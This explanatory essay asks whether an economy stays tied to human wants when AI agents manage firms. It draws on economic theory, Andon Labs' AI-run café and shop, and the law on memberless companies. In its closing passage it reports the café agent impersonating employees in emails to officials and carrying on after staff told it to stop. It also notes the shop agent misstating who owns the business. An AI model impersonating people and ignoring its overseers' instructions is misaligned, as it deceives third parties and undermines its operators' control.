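# Whether markets and wealth stay grounded in human wants when algorithms run firms

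## How the economy is tied to human wants, and what algorithms could change

In a market economy, privately owned firms make most goods and services, based on what they expect to sell. Economists usually say that such an economy serves people, because people buy the goods, do the work and own the firms. This arrangement could change. Computer programs already set prices and pick stocks, and companies have begun to let AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run small businesses. If algorithms came to do the work, manage the firms, buy from one another and perhaps hold the wealth, it would no longer be clear whom production served.

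### From a mine to a household

A firm buys inputs, turns them into something else and sells the result. For example, a mine sells lithium to a battery company, which sells a battery to a carmaker, which sells an electric car to a family. The prices below are invented and leave out taxes, interest and the wear on machines. With those left out, everything a firm takes in goes to its suppliers, to its workers as wages, or to its owners as profit, which is what remains after the firm pays its costs.

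| Firm | Sales | Paid to suppliers | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium mine | $1,000 | $0 | $600 | $400 |
| Battery company | $6,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Carmaker | $30,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |

Together the firms sell $37,000 worth of goods, but adding up their sales counts the lithium three times, once on its own, once in the battery and once in the car. Statisticians therefore include only the $30,000 car in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. Adding up the incomes, $19,600 of wages and $10,400 of profit, gives the same total. This is gross domestic income, which in principle equals GDP.

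The family's purchase is final demand, meaning spending on goods that are not used up in making other goods in the same period. The official definition of GDP, as reprinted by the data site DatasetIQ, divides this spending into household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, with imports subtracted. The battery company's demand for lithium is derived demand, meaning it exists only because someone wants what the lithium helps to make. If families stopped wanting electric cars, the mine would lose the battery company as a customer, even though the mine sells nothing to families directly.

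Final demand and derived demand overlap. Suppose the battery company pays $800 of its $2,000 profit to its owners as a dividend. It keeps the other $1,200 as retained earnings and spends it on a new machine. Since the machine will last for years, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of final demand. But the company wants the machine only for the batteries it will make, so the demand for it is also derived. Final demand, and with it GDP, can therefore rise without households getting more, as it would in an economy that put ever more of its output into machines for making machines.

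### Buying, working and owning

Of the three ties between production and people, buying has the largest figure. Consumers spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures*. That is about 68% of US GDP, which is approximately $33 trillion.

The consumer share of GDP has varied widely. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* lists it as 74% for 1929, 81.8% for 1932, in the depth of the Depression, and 62.7% for 1941. In 1942 it was below 54%, because the country was at war and the government had become a far larger buyer. American production still served human purposes that year, but people were directing it through politics more than through shops. A low consumer share therefore does not by itself show that production has stopped serving people. That depends on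 who the other buyers are and on whose behalf they spend.

Most households get the money they spend from work. Work also gives them some leverage, since a firm that needs workers has to keep them willing to work. Jan Kulveit and co-authors worry about people losing this kind of power. Employee compensation (wages and benefits) was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

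Ownership gives people a claim on profit and, usually, a vote on who runs the firm. That claim is harder to measure because the 50.4% of income that does not go to employees includes rent, interest, the earnings of the self-employed, taxes on production and an allowance for worn-out equipment, as well as profit. Profits rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter, after a rise of $384.0 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Owners do not necessarily receive profits as cash, but a shareholder whose company retains every dollar still owns part of what the company builds and can sell the shares.

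The ties also support one another. In the car example, wages and profits add up to the price of the car. If robots did all the work and prices stayed the same, wages would be zero and profit would be $30,000. There would still be enough income to buy the car, but all of it would belong to the owners.

### Two labour shares

Labour's share of income has fallen substantially, but not by the full ten points between the familiar "about 60%" and 49.6%. About three of those points arise because the two figures are different statistics.

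The older figure comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics series on nonfarm businesses. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in a speech that the labour share in this series stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

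The series differs from the 49.6% measure in what it counts as labour income and in the total it divides by. A self-employed plumber has no employer, so employee compensation includes none of her earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that she earns the same per hour as employees in her sector, and counts that estimate as labour income. It also excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households from the total. Excluding households raises labour's share because it removes the rent that statisticians credit to people who live in their own homes, a large income that involves no employees. Excluding government lowers the share because most of what government adds to GDP is staff pay. On balance, the business figure is higher.

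Employee compensation has never reached 60% of all domestic income in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, which starts in 1929. It peaked at 58.4% in 1970. The share was 49.5% in 1929, so International Business Times was wrong to report that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in which workers get less than half. It would be the second such year, and the first in almost a century.

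Each measure has fallen from its own 2000 level, but by a different amount. Employee compensation fell from 56.6% of domestic income in 2000 to 50.9% in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' latest figure for 2025, and then to 49.6%, a drop of seven points in all. Crosby (2026) noted in *A new low for American workers* that the business-sector share was 63.9% in early 2000, so it has fallen about eleven points.

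Labour's share of income can fall without pay falling, but hourly compensation in the nonfarm business sector, after inflation, was 0.1% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. Among nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 17.8% over the same four quarters while labour cost per unit rose 0.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate. Income is moving towards owners, and work is becoming a weaker link between the economy and human wants. We cannot tell from these figures whether AI is responsible, because the decline in labour's share began some two decades before AI agents were available.

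### A battery company without people

In the 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined what it would take to remove people from the economy altogether. He had used the phrase "ascended economy" in his review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a future in which emulated human minds do the work, to mean an economy that gradually loses all connection to human control. His readers doubted this was possible, and he wrote the essay in reply.

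One example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes technology can improve human life, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The company exists to make a profit, but each of these people wants the profit for the sake of something else. At the end of the supply chain, a suburban mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

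In Alexander's scenario, a genetic algorithm first replaces the inventor. The algorithm generates many designs, keeps the best and varies them again. This removes one of the jobs that tie the company to human wants, along with someone who cared what the batteries were for. Robots then replace the workers, which removes nearly all the remaining jobs. Finally, an algorithm that runs the business replaces the chief executive, the last person on salary. Alexander argues that each replacement is a good decision for a profit-seeking company, so the outcome can come about without anyone intending it.

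The next two replacements are different because they lengthen the ties to human wants without necessarily cutting them. First, an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund (a pool of money that buys stakes in companies) replaces the human shareholders. The tie of ownership holds as long as the fund has human investors who can ask for their money back. Then the car buyers disappear, and the company instead makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. The tie of buying may still hold, because the raw materials could end up in something a household wants, just as the lithium did.

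Only the last step of Alexander's scenario breaks both ties to human wants. He supposes that algorithms run firms everywhere, so that algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which sell to other algorithm-run companies without end. Mines, roads and robot factories would keep multiplying, and GDP would keep rising because statisticians would count them all as investment. He calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

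In his Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander was not sure that an economy could lose its tie to human wants. He reasons that the first firms must have sold to people, the next ones to those firms, and so on, so every firm ought to trace back to some human want. People should likewise be the "stockholders of last resort", since a human put up the first money, though he adds a question mark to this point. The argument explains well how firms begin but is weaker on how they continue. A steelmaker that started out supplying carmakers need not close when they do if robot builders will buy its steel.

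Alexander gives a similar example, in which one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The pair could go on expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. He sees no reason for a person to finance such a loop on purpose, so it would have to arise by accident. Small errors could add up along a supply chain. Suppose a hundred layers of firms stand between a raw-material company and any household. If each layer preserved 99% of what the layer before it wanted, about 37% would survive the whole chain. This calculation assumes that buyers never object, but a firm that supplies the wrong thing normally loses the sale. Drift would therefore have to happen in ways that customers along the chain do not notice or do not mind. Alexander's possible real-life example is a proposal to build floating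 platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the ocean, though he could not say whose needs that served.

He also considers people giving software wants of its own. For example, a philanthropist might endow an automated charity to support mathematical research forever. Its influence would depend on its share of the money. If it held 0.1% of the total, the economy would shift towards mathematics by about 0.1% and otherwise go on serving people.

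In a comment under the essay, a reader signing as Graeme made what may be the best objection. He argued that billions of consumers already exist, and that even if automation made almost all of them economically obsolete, a few million very rich people who owned the first AI systems would remain. On this view the economy would still serve human wants, but those of far fewer people. That outcome is less strange than the pointless economy, and probably more likely. Alexander did not expect his scenario to come true, because he thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

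### Advising, managing and holding wealth

The battery story runs together several things that an owner might hand over to an algorithm, and it helps to pull them apart.

Sometimes an algorithm only advises. It suggests a price or a stock to buy, and a person decides. All three ties then stay as they were, although a person who accepts every suggestion is deciding less than their formal role implies.

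An AI-run firm is one managed by an algorithm, whoever owns it. The algorithm chooses suppliers, sets prices and hires, and the owners see the results. This weakens the economy's tie to human wants through work, because it removes the managers and perhaps the staff. The tie through ownership remains, because the shareholders can still take the profit and switch the algorithm off. The DAO, a leaderless investment fund that Slate Star Codex gives as an example, was a primitive case. Software moved the money, but members supplied it and voted on where it went.

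Or an algorithm may hold the wealth. Alexander describes a ride-hailing service with no company behind it, only code that takes a small cut of each fare to pay for computing power. In his version, a little of the profit may go to the programmer. Without that payment, the service would be an ownerless firm, because no person would have a claim on its earnings, directly or through other firms.

Better AI can lead a business to go from using AI for advice to letting it manage, and competition may speed up that change. The owners would still keep their claim on the firm. A firm would have no owners only if they gave up or lost that claim, or if someone founded the firm without owners, and in each case the law would have to allow it. A forecast that AI will replace human managers is therefore not evidence that firms will lose their owners.

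Four questions remain open. Who do firms produce for when more and more of their direct customers are other firms? Who can claim the wealth if companies retain their profits and hold one another's shares? What backs money once programs make most of the payments? And what does "value" mean under these conditions? Alexander mentions a case in which two bidding algorithms accidentally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

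## What it means for a market to serve human wants

Scott Alexander's battery economy becomes pointless only when no person is left at the end of the supply chain. Having a person there is a low standard, because an economy can sell to people and still serve most of them badly. "Serving human wants" can mean at least four things, and firms respond directly to only one of them.

A person wants something if she would choose to have it. She needs it if she will come to serious harm without it. Her demand for it is the amount she would buy at a given price with the money she has. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her.

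Wants, needs, welfare and demand often differ. A man with undiagnosed diabetes may need insulin without wanting it. A smoker wants cigarettes and buys them, though they will probably shorten his life. A hungry woman with no money wants bread and needs it, but her demand for bread is zero. Firms earn money by meeting demand, so wants, needs and welfare affect what they produce only through what people pay. Sellers can also create some of the wants they then satisfy.

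### From Smith to Hutt

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". He thought this too obvious to need proof, but complained in the same passage (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013) that the mercantile system, the trade policy of his day, almost constantly sacrificed consumers to producers. He was therefore saying what production ought to be for.

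The Austrian economist Carl Menger explained in 1871 how consumers' wants reach firms that never meet a consumer. He called things that satisfy needs directly, such as bread, goods of the first order. Flour is a good of the second order, and wheat is a good of the third. In a chapter reprinted in Mises Daily's *The Value of Goods of Higher Order*, he argued that flour gets its value from the value people expect the bread to have, never the reverse. Equipment for making ice can therefore be valuable in winter, when ice is worthless, because people will want ice later.

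In his *Principles of Economics*, Menger also asked what would happen if people lost their taste for tobacco. Tobacco leaves, cigar-making machines and the skills of the graders in Havana would all stop being goods, because demand for them derives from that taste. The farmland would remain a good, because it could grow something else. But Menger defined a good as something that can help to satisfy a human need, so his conclusion is partly true by definition. It does not show that firms would stop paying for such things. In Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, each company would go on accepting the other's product, even though neither product would be a good by Menger's definition.

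Consumer sovereignty is the idea that what consumers choose to buy determines what firms produce. Economists usually trace the term to William Harold Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, shows that Hutt meant it as an ideal for judging economic systems. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt paid only passing attention to welfare or efficiency. He was concerned with power. If consumers could decide what to buy and refuse, governments, cartels and trade unions could not decide for them. Hutt disliked much of the popular taste of his time, but he thought a free society had to tolerate it.

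Hutt was building on an older comparison between shopping and voting. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that in the market "every penny gives a right of vote", which means that richer people get more votes. Hutt acknowledged this in a 1932 letter, where he claimed that competition had the impartiality of the ballot box, "excluding the complication of unequal distribution of wealth". He argued that because poor people are numerous and the goods they buy often become cheaper to make in large quantities, the market might serve them even better than it serves the rich. This is a fair description of cheap clothing but a poor one of anything in limited supply, such as city land, where one person's extra spending raises the price for everyone else.

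### Shares that sum to one

Neither Smith nor Hutt explained how consumers come to have enough money to buy everything that firms produce. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) builds the answer into its model. It proves that, under certain conditions, there is a set of prices at which no market has more demand than supply, and only free goods are in surplus. Firms and consumers in the model take prices as given. Each firm chooses the most profitable production plan, and each consumer buys the combination of goods she likes best among those she can afford.

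What she can afford depends on her endowment, meaning whatever she has before trading starts, such as land, goods and hours in which she could work. It also depends on her shares in firms. In the notation of Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, consumer *i* faces this limit:

p·xᵢ ≤ p·eᵢ + Σⱼ θᵢⱼ πⱼ

Here p is the list of prices, xᵢ is what she consumes and eᵢ is her endowment. The profit of firm *j* is πⱼ, and θᵢⱼ is the fraction of that profit that belongs to her. The model adds one more condition, which applies to every firm *j*:

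Σᵢ θᵢⱼ = 1

Consumers' shares in each firm add up to the whole firm, so all profits go to consumers. Their combined budget is therefore the value of all endowments plus all profits. Profit is the value of what a firm makes minus the value of what it uses up, so consumers can together afford exactly what the economy has once production is over. Arrow and Debreu use this step in their proof to show that markets clear.

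The car from the lithium example sold for $30,000, of which $19,600 was wages and $10,400 was profit. If people own every share, they can claim the full $30,000. If people's shares in each firm add up to only 0.8, they can claim $8,320 of the profit, or $27,920 including wages. No consumer has a claim to the remaining $2,080, so either goods of that value go unsold or a buyer that is not a person takes them. In the extreme case of an ownerless firm, people's shares add up to zero.

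The gap grows as wages shrink, because wages go to people no matter who owns the firm. If robots did all the work, the same missing fifth would be $6,000 of the car's $30,000 price.

In this model, a firm that retains earnings is still tied to human wants. Arrow and Debreu treat the same good on two dates as two different goods, so a firm's plan includes what it invests now and what it sells later. A firm that reinvests is choosing a plan with later sales, and its shareholders own the result. The number of dates is finite, however, so no firm in the model can put off paying its owners forever.

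In *How Mathematics Obscures Conceptual Errors in Arrow-Debreu General Equilibrium Model*, Ellerman (2020) argues the condition rests on a mistake about property. Shareholders own a corporation, but the corporation earns the profit from production only if it hires the other inputs and produces the goods itself. If it instead rents out its factory, as Chrysler did in the 1950s when it leased a Detroit car-body plant to Packard, the tenant keeps the profit. Ellerman prefers Lionel McKenzie's 1954 model, in which doubling all inputs exactly doubles output, and profits are zero, so shareholders have nothing to divide.

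This is a good objection to how Arrow and Debreu describe firms, but it does not remove the need for owners. If profits are zero, all income goes to whoever supplies the labour, land, factories and robots. People can buy the whole output only if people own all of these. A robot that no person owned would leave people with too little income to buy the whole output, as an unowned share would.

### What the first welfare theorem promises

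The first welfare theorem is economists' precise version of the claim that markets serve people. It says that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change in the allocation of goods would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem assumes that nobody is large enough to influence prices, that people can always think of some small change they would prefer, and that one person's consumption or production does not directly harm or help anyone else.

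Quint proves it by contradiction. Suppose some other feasible plan made one person, Bob, better off and nobody worse off. Bob was already buying the best goods he could afford, so at the same prices his new goods must cost more than his old ones. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or those people could already have bought something better with the same money. The new plan is therefore worth more in total, and since endowments have not changed, at least one firm must be earning more profit than before. But every firm was already earning as much as it could, so no such plan exists.

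The step from consumers to firms works only because consumers receive everything that firms produce. Suppose an ownerless firm buys a fifth of all goods and locks them in a warehouse. Opening the warehouse could make Bob better off without any firm producing more. Every market would be in balance and every firm would be maximising profit, but the result would still be wasteful for people.

The theorem would apply again if the warehouse firm were counted as a consumer. Arrow and Debreu describe consumers as "typically families or individuals", but they also allow institutions. If the firm had preferences of its own and owned all its shares, consumers' shares in it would again sum to one and the outcome would be efficient. Taking goods out of the warehouse would make the firm worse off, and that would count as a loss in judging efficiency. The ownership condition therefore ties firms to people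 only if the consumers are people.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what happens to these results when market participants are artificial. They focus on a less extreme case, in which AI agents shop for people but get what those people want somewhat wrong. If many agents make the same mistake, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

### One dollar, one vote

The theorem is silent about who gets what. If one man owned everything and would miss any of it, that would be efficient too.

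Negishi (1960) showed in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility. A person's utility is a number that is higher the more she likes what she has. Her weight in the sum is one divided by the utility she would gain from an extra dollar (her marginal utility of income).

*The Market's Social Welfare Function* (DeLong, 2003) assumes that the market's outcome maximises some weighted sum of people's well-being. Moving a crumb of bread from John to Kate, or from Kate to John, then cannot raise the sum. John's weight times the benefit he gets from a crumb must therefore equal Kate's weight times the benefit she gets from it. If a crumb benefits Kate ten times as much as John, her weight must be a tenth of his.

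An extra dollar usually means more to someone who has few, so the poor get the small weights. If utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to her utility, then each person's weight equals her wealth, as DeLong pointed out in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call this principle "one dollar one vote". Fetter's remark about pennies is therefore close to a theorem. The weights describe the outcome of ordinary buying and selling, and nobody chooses them.

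An example with two people shows how much the weights can matter. An economy has 100 units of bread and 100 units of computing. A rich man owns 99% of each and a poor woman owns 1%, so if everything together is worth 100, he has 99 to spend and she has 1. She buys only bread. He spends 10% of his wealth on bread and the rest on computing, until he discovers that he can turn bread into fuel and raises his bread spending to 50%.

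| | Before he wants fuel | After |
|---|---|---|
| His spending on bread | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| Her spending on bread | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Price of a unit of bread | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| Bread he gets | 90.8 units | 98.0 units |
| Bread she gets | 9.2 units | 2.0 units |

She is as hungry as before, she owns the same things, and there is as much bread as ever. But her one unit of computing, which used to buy about 8.2 units of bread, now buys slightly less than one.

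Both outcomes are efficient. Consumer sovereignty also holds in both, since their purchases determine where the bread goes, and the fuel satisfies a human want. But with logarithmic utility, his wants get 99 times the weight of hers. If the weights were equal, the sum of their utilities would be highest when she got 90.9 units of bread before he wanted fuel and 66.7 afterwards. She would still get less bread once he wanted fuel, but she would not go hungry because of it.

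The drop is this steep because the supply of bread is fixed. If producers could turn a unit of computing into a unit of bread and back, the two prices would always be equal, and she would get 2.0 units whatever he wanted. Real supply is somewhere in between, because farmers can plant more wheat but cannot make more land. The arithmetic would be the same if the other 99 belonged to an ownerless firm, but the fuel might then satisfy no human want.

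Some economists would reject the comparison between his wants and hers. Lange (1942), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, noted that adding up welfare requires comparing what a dollar means to a poor person and to a rich one, and that critics doubted whether anyone could know this. Negishi's theorem does not need this comparison, because if one person's utility is measured on a scale ten times as large, her weight falls to a tenth and the allocation stays the same. But the complaint that the market gives her too little weight does need it. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the comparison by pointing to what people can notice. A starving person notices the food that a first dollar buys, while someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day is unlikely to notice one dollar more. Noticeable differences therefore give a rough common unit, which is enough for extreme cases like this one.

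In *Negishi Welfare Weights*, Stanton (2010) found that economists also use the weights in models of climate policy. Many of the people relying on the weights do not know about this use. A model that simply maximised the world's welfare would recommend evening out incomes between rich and poor regions. Negishi weights prevent this by treating the existing distribution of income as fixed.

### Hunger without a shortage

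Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) describes real famines that resemble the bread example. He argued that whether people eat depends on their entitlements, meaning everything they can lawfully get by using what they own, selling their work or drawing on public support. A person's entitlements can collapse while food is plentiful nearby.

Sen's main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. He calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above its level in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the price of rice rose with them. Farm labourers and fishermen, whose earnings lagged behind, could no longer buy enough. In the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973, the harvest did fail. But food prices there rose little because the hungry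 had no money to buy it, and some food left the province for places where people could pay.

Peter Bowbrick disputed the Bengal figures in 1986, arguing that Sen had relied on bad crop statistics and that Bengal really was short of rice. Wartime Bengal was also not a textbook competitive market, because governments restricted the grain trade between provinces. But Sen's broader argument holds even in imperfect markets, as long as food goes to those who can pay and some people's ability to pay can fall much faster than the supply of food.

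Arrow and Debreu ruled out starvation in their model by assumption. They excluded any set of goods too small to keep a person alive, and their first theorem assumes that everyone could live on what they already have and still have some of every good left to sell. They called the first theorem's assumption "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem makes a weaker assumption, that each person can supply at least one kind of labour that is always useful in production. Neither theorem would cover someone who owned no land or shares and whose labour had been made worthless by machines.

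### An endowment and a monument

This suggests defining production as serving human wants if at least one living person wants the product, or something it helps to make, and if people can redirect the money that funds it when their wants change. How well production serves human wants depends on how many people's wants count, and how much.

Perpetual endowments are a hard case for this definition. Suppose a merchant who died in 1750 left land whose rent must buy candles for a chapel forever. Living people want the candles if villagers still worship there, but if the chapel is locked and empty and the trustees have no power to change the terms, the candles are made for nobody alive. English courts can redirect a charity's money when its original purpose becomes impossible, which is one way for living people to take back control.

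The merchant's own wish for the candles doesn't count under this test. If the wants of the dead counted forever, nearly every firm would pass, even one without an owner, because someone once had a reason to found it. A better defence of the candles is that living people want courts to honour wills, since they hope that others will honour theirs. On that view, the endowment serves human wants for as long as living people support the practice.

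A ruler who taxes farmers to build himself a tomb passes the test because he is alive, wants the tomb, and can stop the work whenever he likes. The farmers may need the grain that feeds the masons, but their wants count for almost nothing. One of Alexander's readers imagined an economy run for a few million owners of AI systems, which would pass for the same reason. If the ruler died and the masons kept building because nobody had the authority to stop them, the tomb would fail the test, like the candles in the empty chapel.

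## Firms run by AI, and whether a firm can belong to nobody

The masons kept building the dead ruler's tomb because nobody had the authority to stop them. In an ordinary firm, the owners can stop the work, even if they never visit the factory.

Large companies have long been managed by people who don't own them. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described American corporations whose scattered shareholders left nearly all decisions to salaried managers. Replacing those managers with software would not change who owned the firm, so whether a firm can belong to nobody is mainly a legal question.

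### Simon's forecast

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote about the management half of the problem in a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* He expected that by 1985 machines would be technically able to do any job in a company, including management, but that companies would still employ people because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine serves customers twice as well as a person and orders supplies ten times as well. As long as machines are scarce, the company does best if the machine orders the supplies and the person serves the customers. Simon thought people would keep work that involved rough physical surroundings or meeting people face to face, but his argument does not establish what that work would pay.

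He was much too early, but one café in Stockholm now divides its work roughly as he predicted, with people making the coffee and an AI agent managing the business. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Brooks, 2026) quotes Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista there who felt safe in his own job but thought "middle bosses" should worry about theirs.

### A café in Stockholm

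The café belongs to Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents real money and real businesses to see how they go wrong. Andon Labs previously worked with the AI company Anthropic on a vending machine run by an agent. Anthropic considered an office vending business a good first test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave the lease for a café and a budget of just over $21,000 to Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini model. Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for serving food, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The café opened in mid-April 2026.

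By May 11, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, so its funds had fallen by more than $16,000. If the sales revenue went into the same account, it had spent about $22,000. Brooks reports that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. These included an early $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. If Mona paid the deposit from this budget, it accounts for most of the fall, and the café may eventually get it back.

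The sales figures are harder to excuse. PYMNTS reports that the café took in about $4,660 in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Neither deal looks like ordinary demand for coffee, and together they make up 27% of the total if it includes both. A week after Andon Labs wrote about the opening weeks on May 4, total sales were only about $1,000 higher, less than half the earlier weekly pace.

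Mona also made purchasing mistakes. It ordered 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times, and on some days the baristas had no bread for sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of placing it.

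The novelty does not seem to have lasted. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in only $100 a day, less than a barista's wages.

### A shop in San Francisco

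Andon Labs' other business is Andon Market, a shop that also opened in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 and a corporate card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. One product is a tungsten cube that the shop buys for $162 and sells for $225, leaving $63 towards rent and wages.

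In August, news outlets reported that the shop's AI had become the first to fire a human. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, gives a less dramatic account. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

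This is hard to reconcile with his claim to Fortune (2026) that agents were now running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. The agents do make most of the everyday decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna described making dozens a day and asking "the Board", a group of Andon Labs staff, when it got stuck. But people intervened in the decision that mattered most to an employee, and they had started the process that led to it.

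Luna's statements about who owns the shop are also unreliable. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, it first described the shop as "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." A few questions later, it called itself the owner and said that if the staff unionised, they would bargain with Luna. The first answer is correct. Andon Labs also formally employs the staff, so a union would have to bargain with the company. Luna receives no pay and has no shares.

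The shop had not made a profit by August. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was losing money, though the staff were content.

### Who keeps them open

Both businesses lose money, so somebody other than their customers must want them to exist. The café had less than $5,000 in May and was still open in November, and it is hard to see how it lasted that long without more money from Andon Labs. The founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they had no plans for a chain of AI-run shops but believed this future was "coming regardless". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. Both explanations may be right. Andon Labs has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a company that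 tests AI agents benefits when people talk about them.

The café therefore sells coffee to a few people and provides evidence, or publicity, to others who pay for it. It still serves human wants in the sense that living people want what it produces and can redirect the money. If Andon Labs loses interest, it can close the café even if Mona recommends keeping it open. A café with the same finances but no owner would probably have closed months ago.

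These trials are weaker evidence of how well AI can manage, because many new cafés lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a matching café with a human in charge. Luna and Mona also run on particular models, and a newer one with a better memory might avoid mistakes such as repeatedly buying napkins. The trials do show that a company can already hand an agent most of a manager's work without changing who owns the business.

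### A company with no members

Company law is usually written for firms with people in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. It needs no board, and its owners, called members, can write almost any management rules into a contract called the operating agreement.

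Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained in 2014 how someone could use this flexibility to create a company with no people in it. The steps are simple:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money, and the program itself, to the company.
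4. She resigns as a member.

The program now runs a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. On Bayern's reading, the founder can therefore write an exception that allows the last step. Delaware's LLC law is less helpful to her, because a company whose last member leaves generally dissolves unless a new one joins.

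The company may still have an owner even if it has no members. Under the model act, a member who resigns loses her vote but keeps her right to whatever the company pays out, unless she gives that right away. A founder who resigned and kept it would have a claim on the profits but no way to make the program pay them out.

Two companies could also own each other. Suppose company A is the only member of company B, and B is the only member of A, after the founder resigns from both. Each company has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies. The shares in each company still add up to one, but A's profit belongs to B and B's to A, so people own no share of either. Arrow and Debreu's model rules this out, because every share in it belongs to a consumer.

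The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in 2018 that courts were unlikely to accept a company without members, since legislatures had never meant to allow one. The operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is also unclear whom it binds or who could enforce it once the last member has left. No court appears to have settled the matter, and a judge who disliked the idea of a memberless company would have several ways to avoid allowing one.

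### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the problem was wider than one loophole. He found that in most countries an algorithm could lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company. He expected such companies to do best at crime, because nobody can send an algorithm to prison. If one government tightened its rules, the companies could move their registration elsewhere. Governments that compete for registrations would therefore have little reason to be strict.

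He also worried that an algorithm could hide what it was behind a company's name. Mona, which had no company of its own, did something similar with employees' names. PYMNTS reports that it signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After staff told it to stop, it signed with another employee's name.

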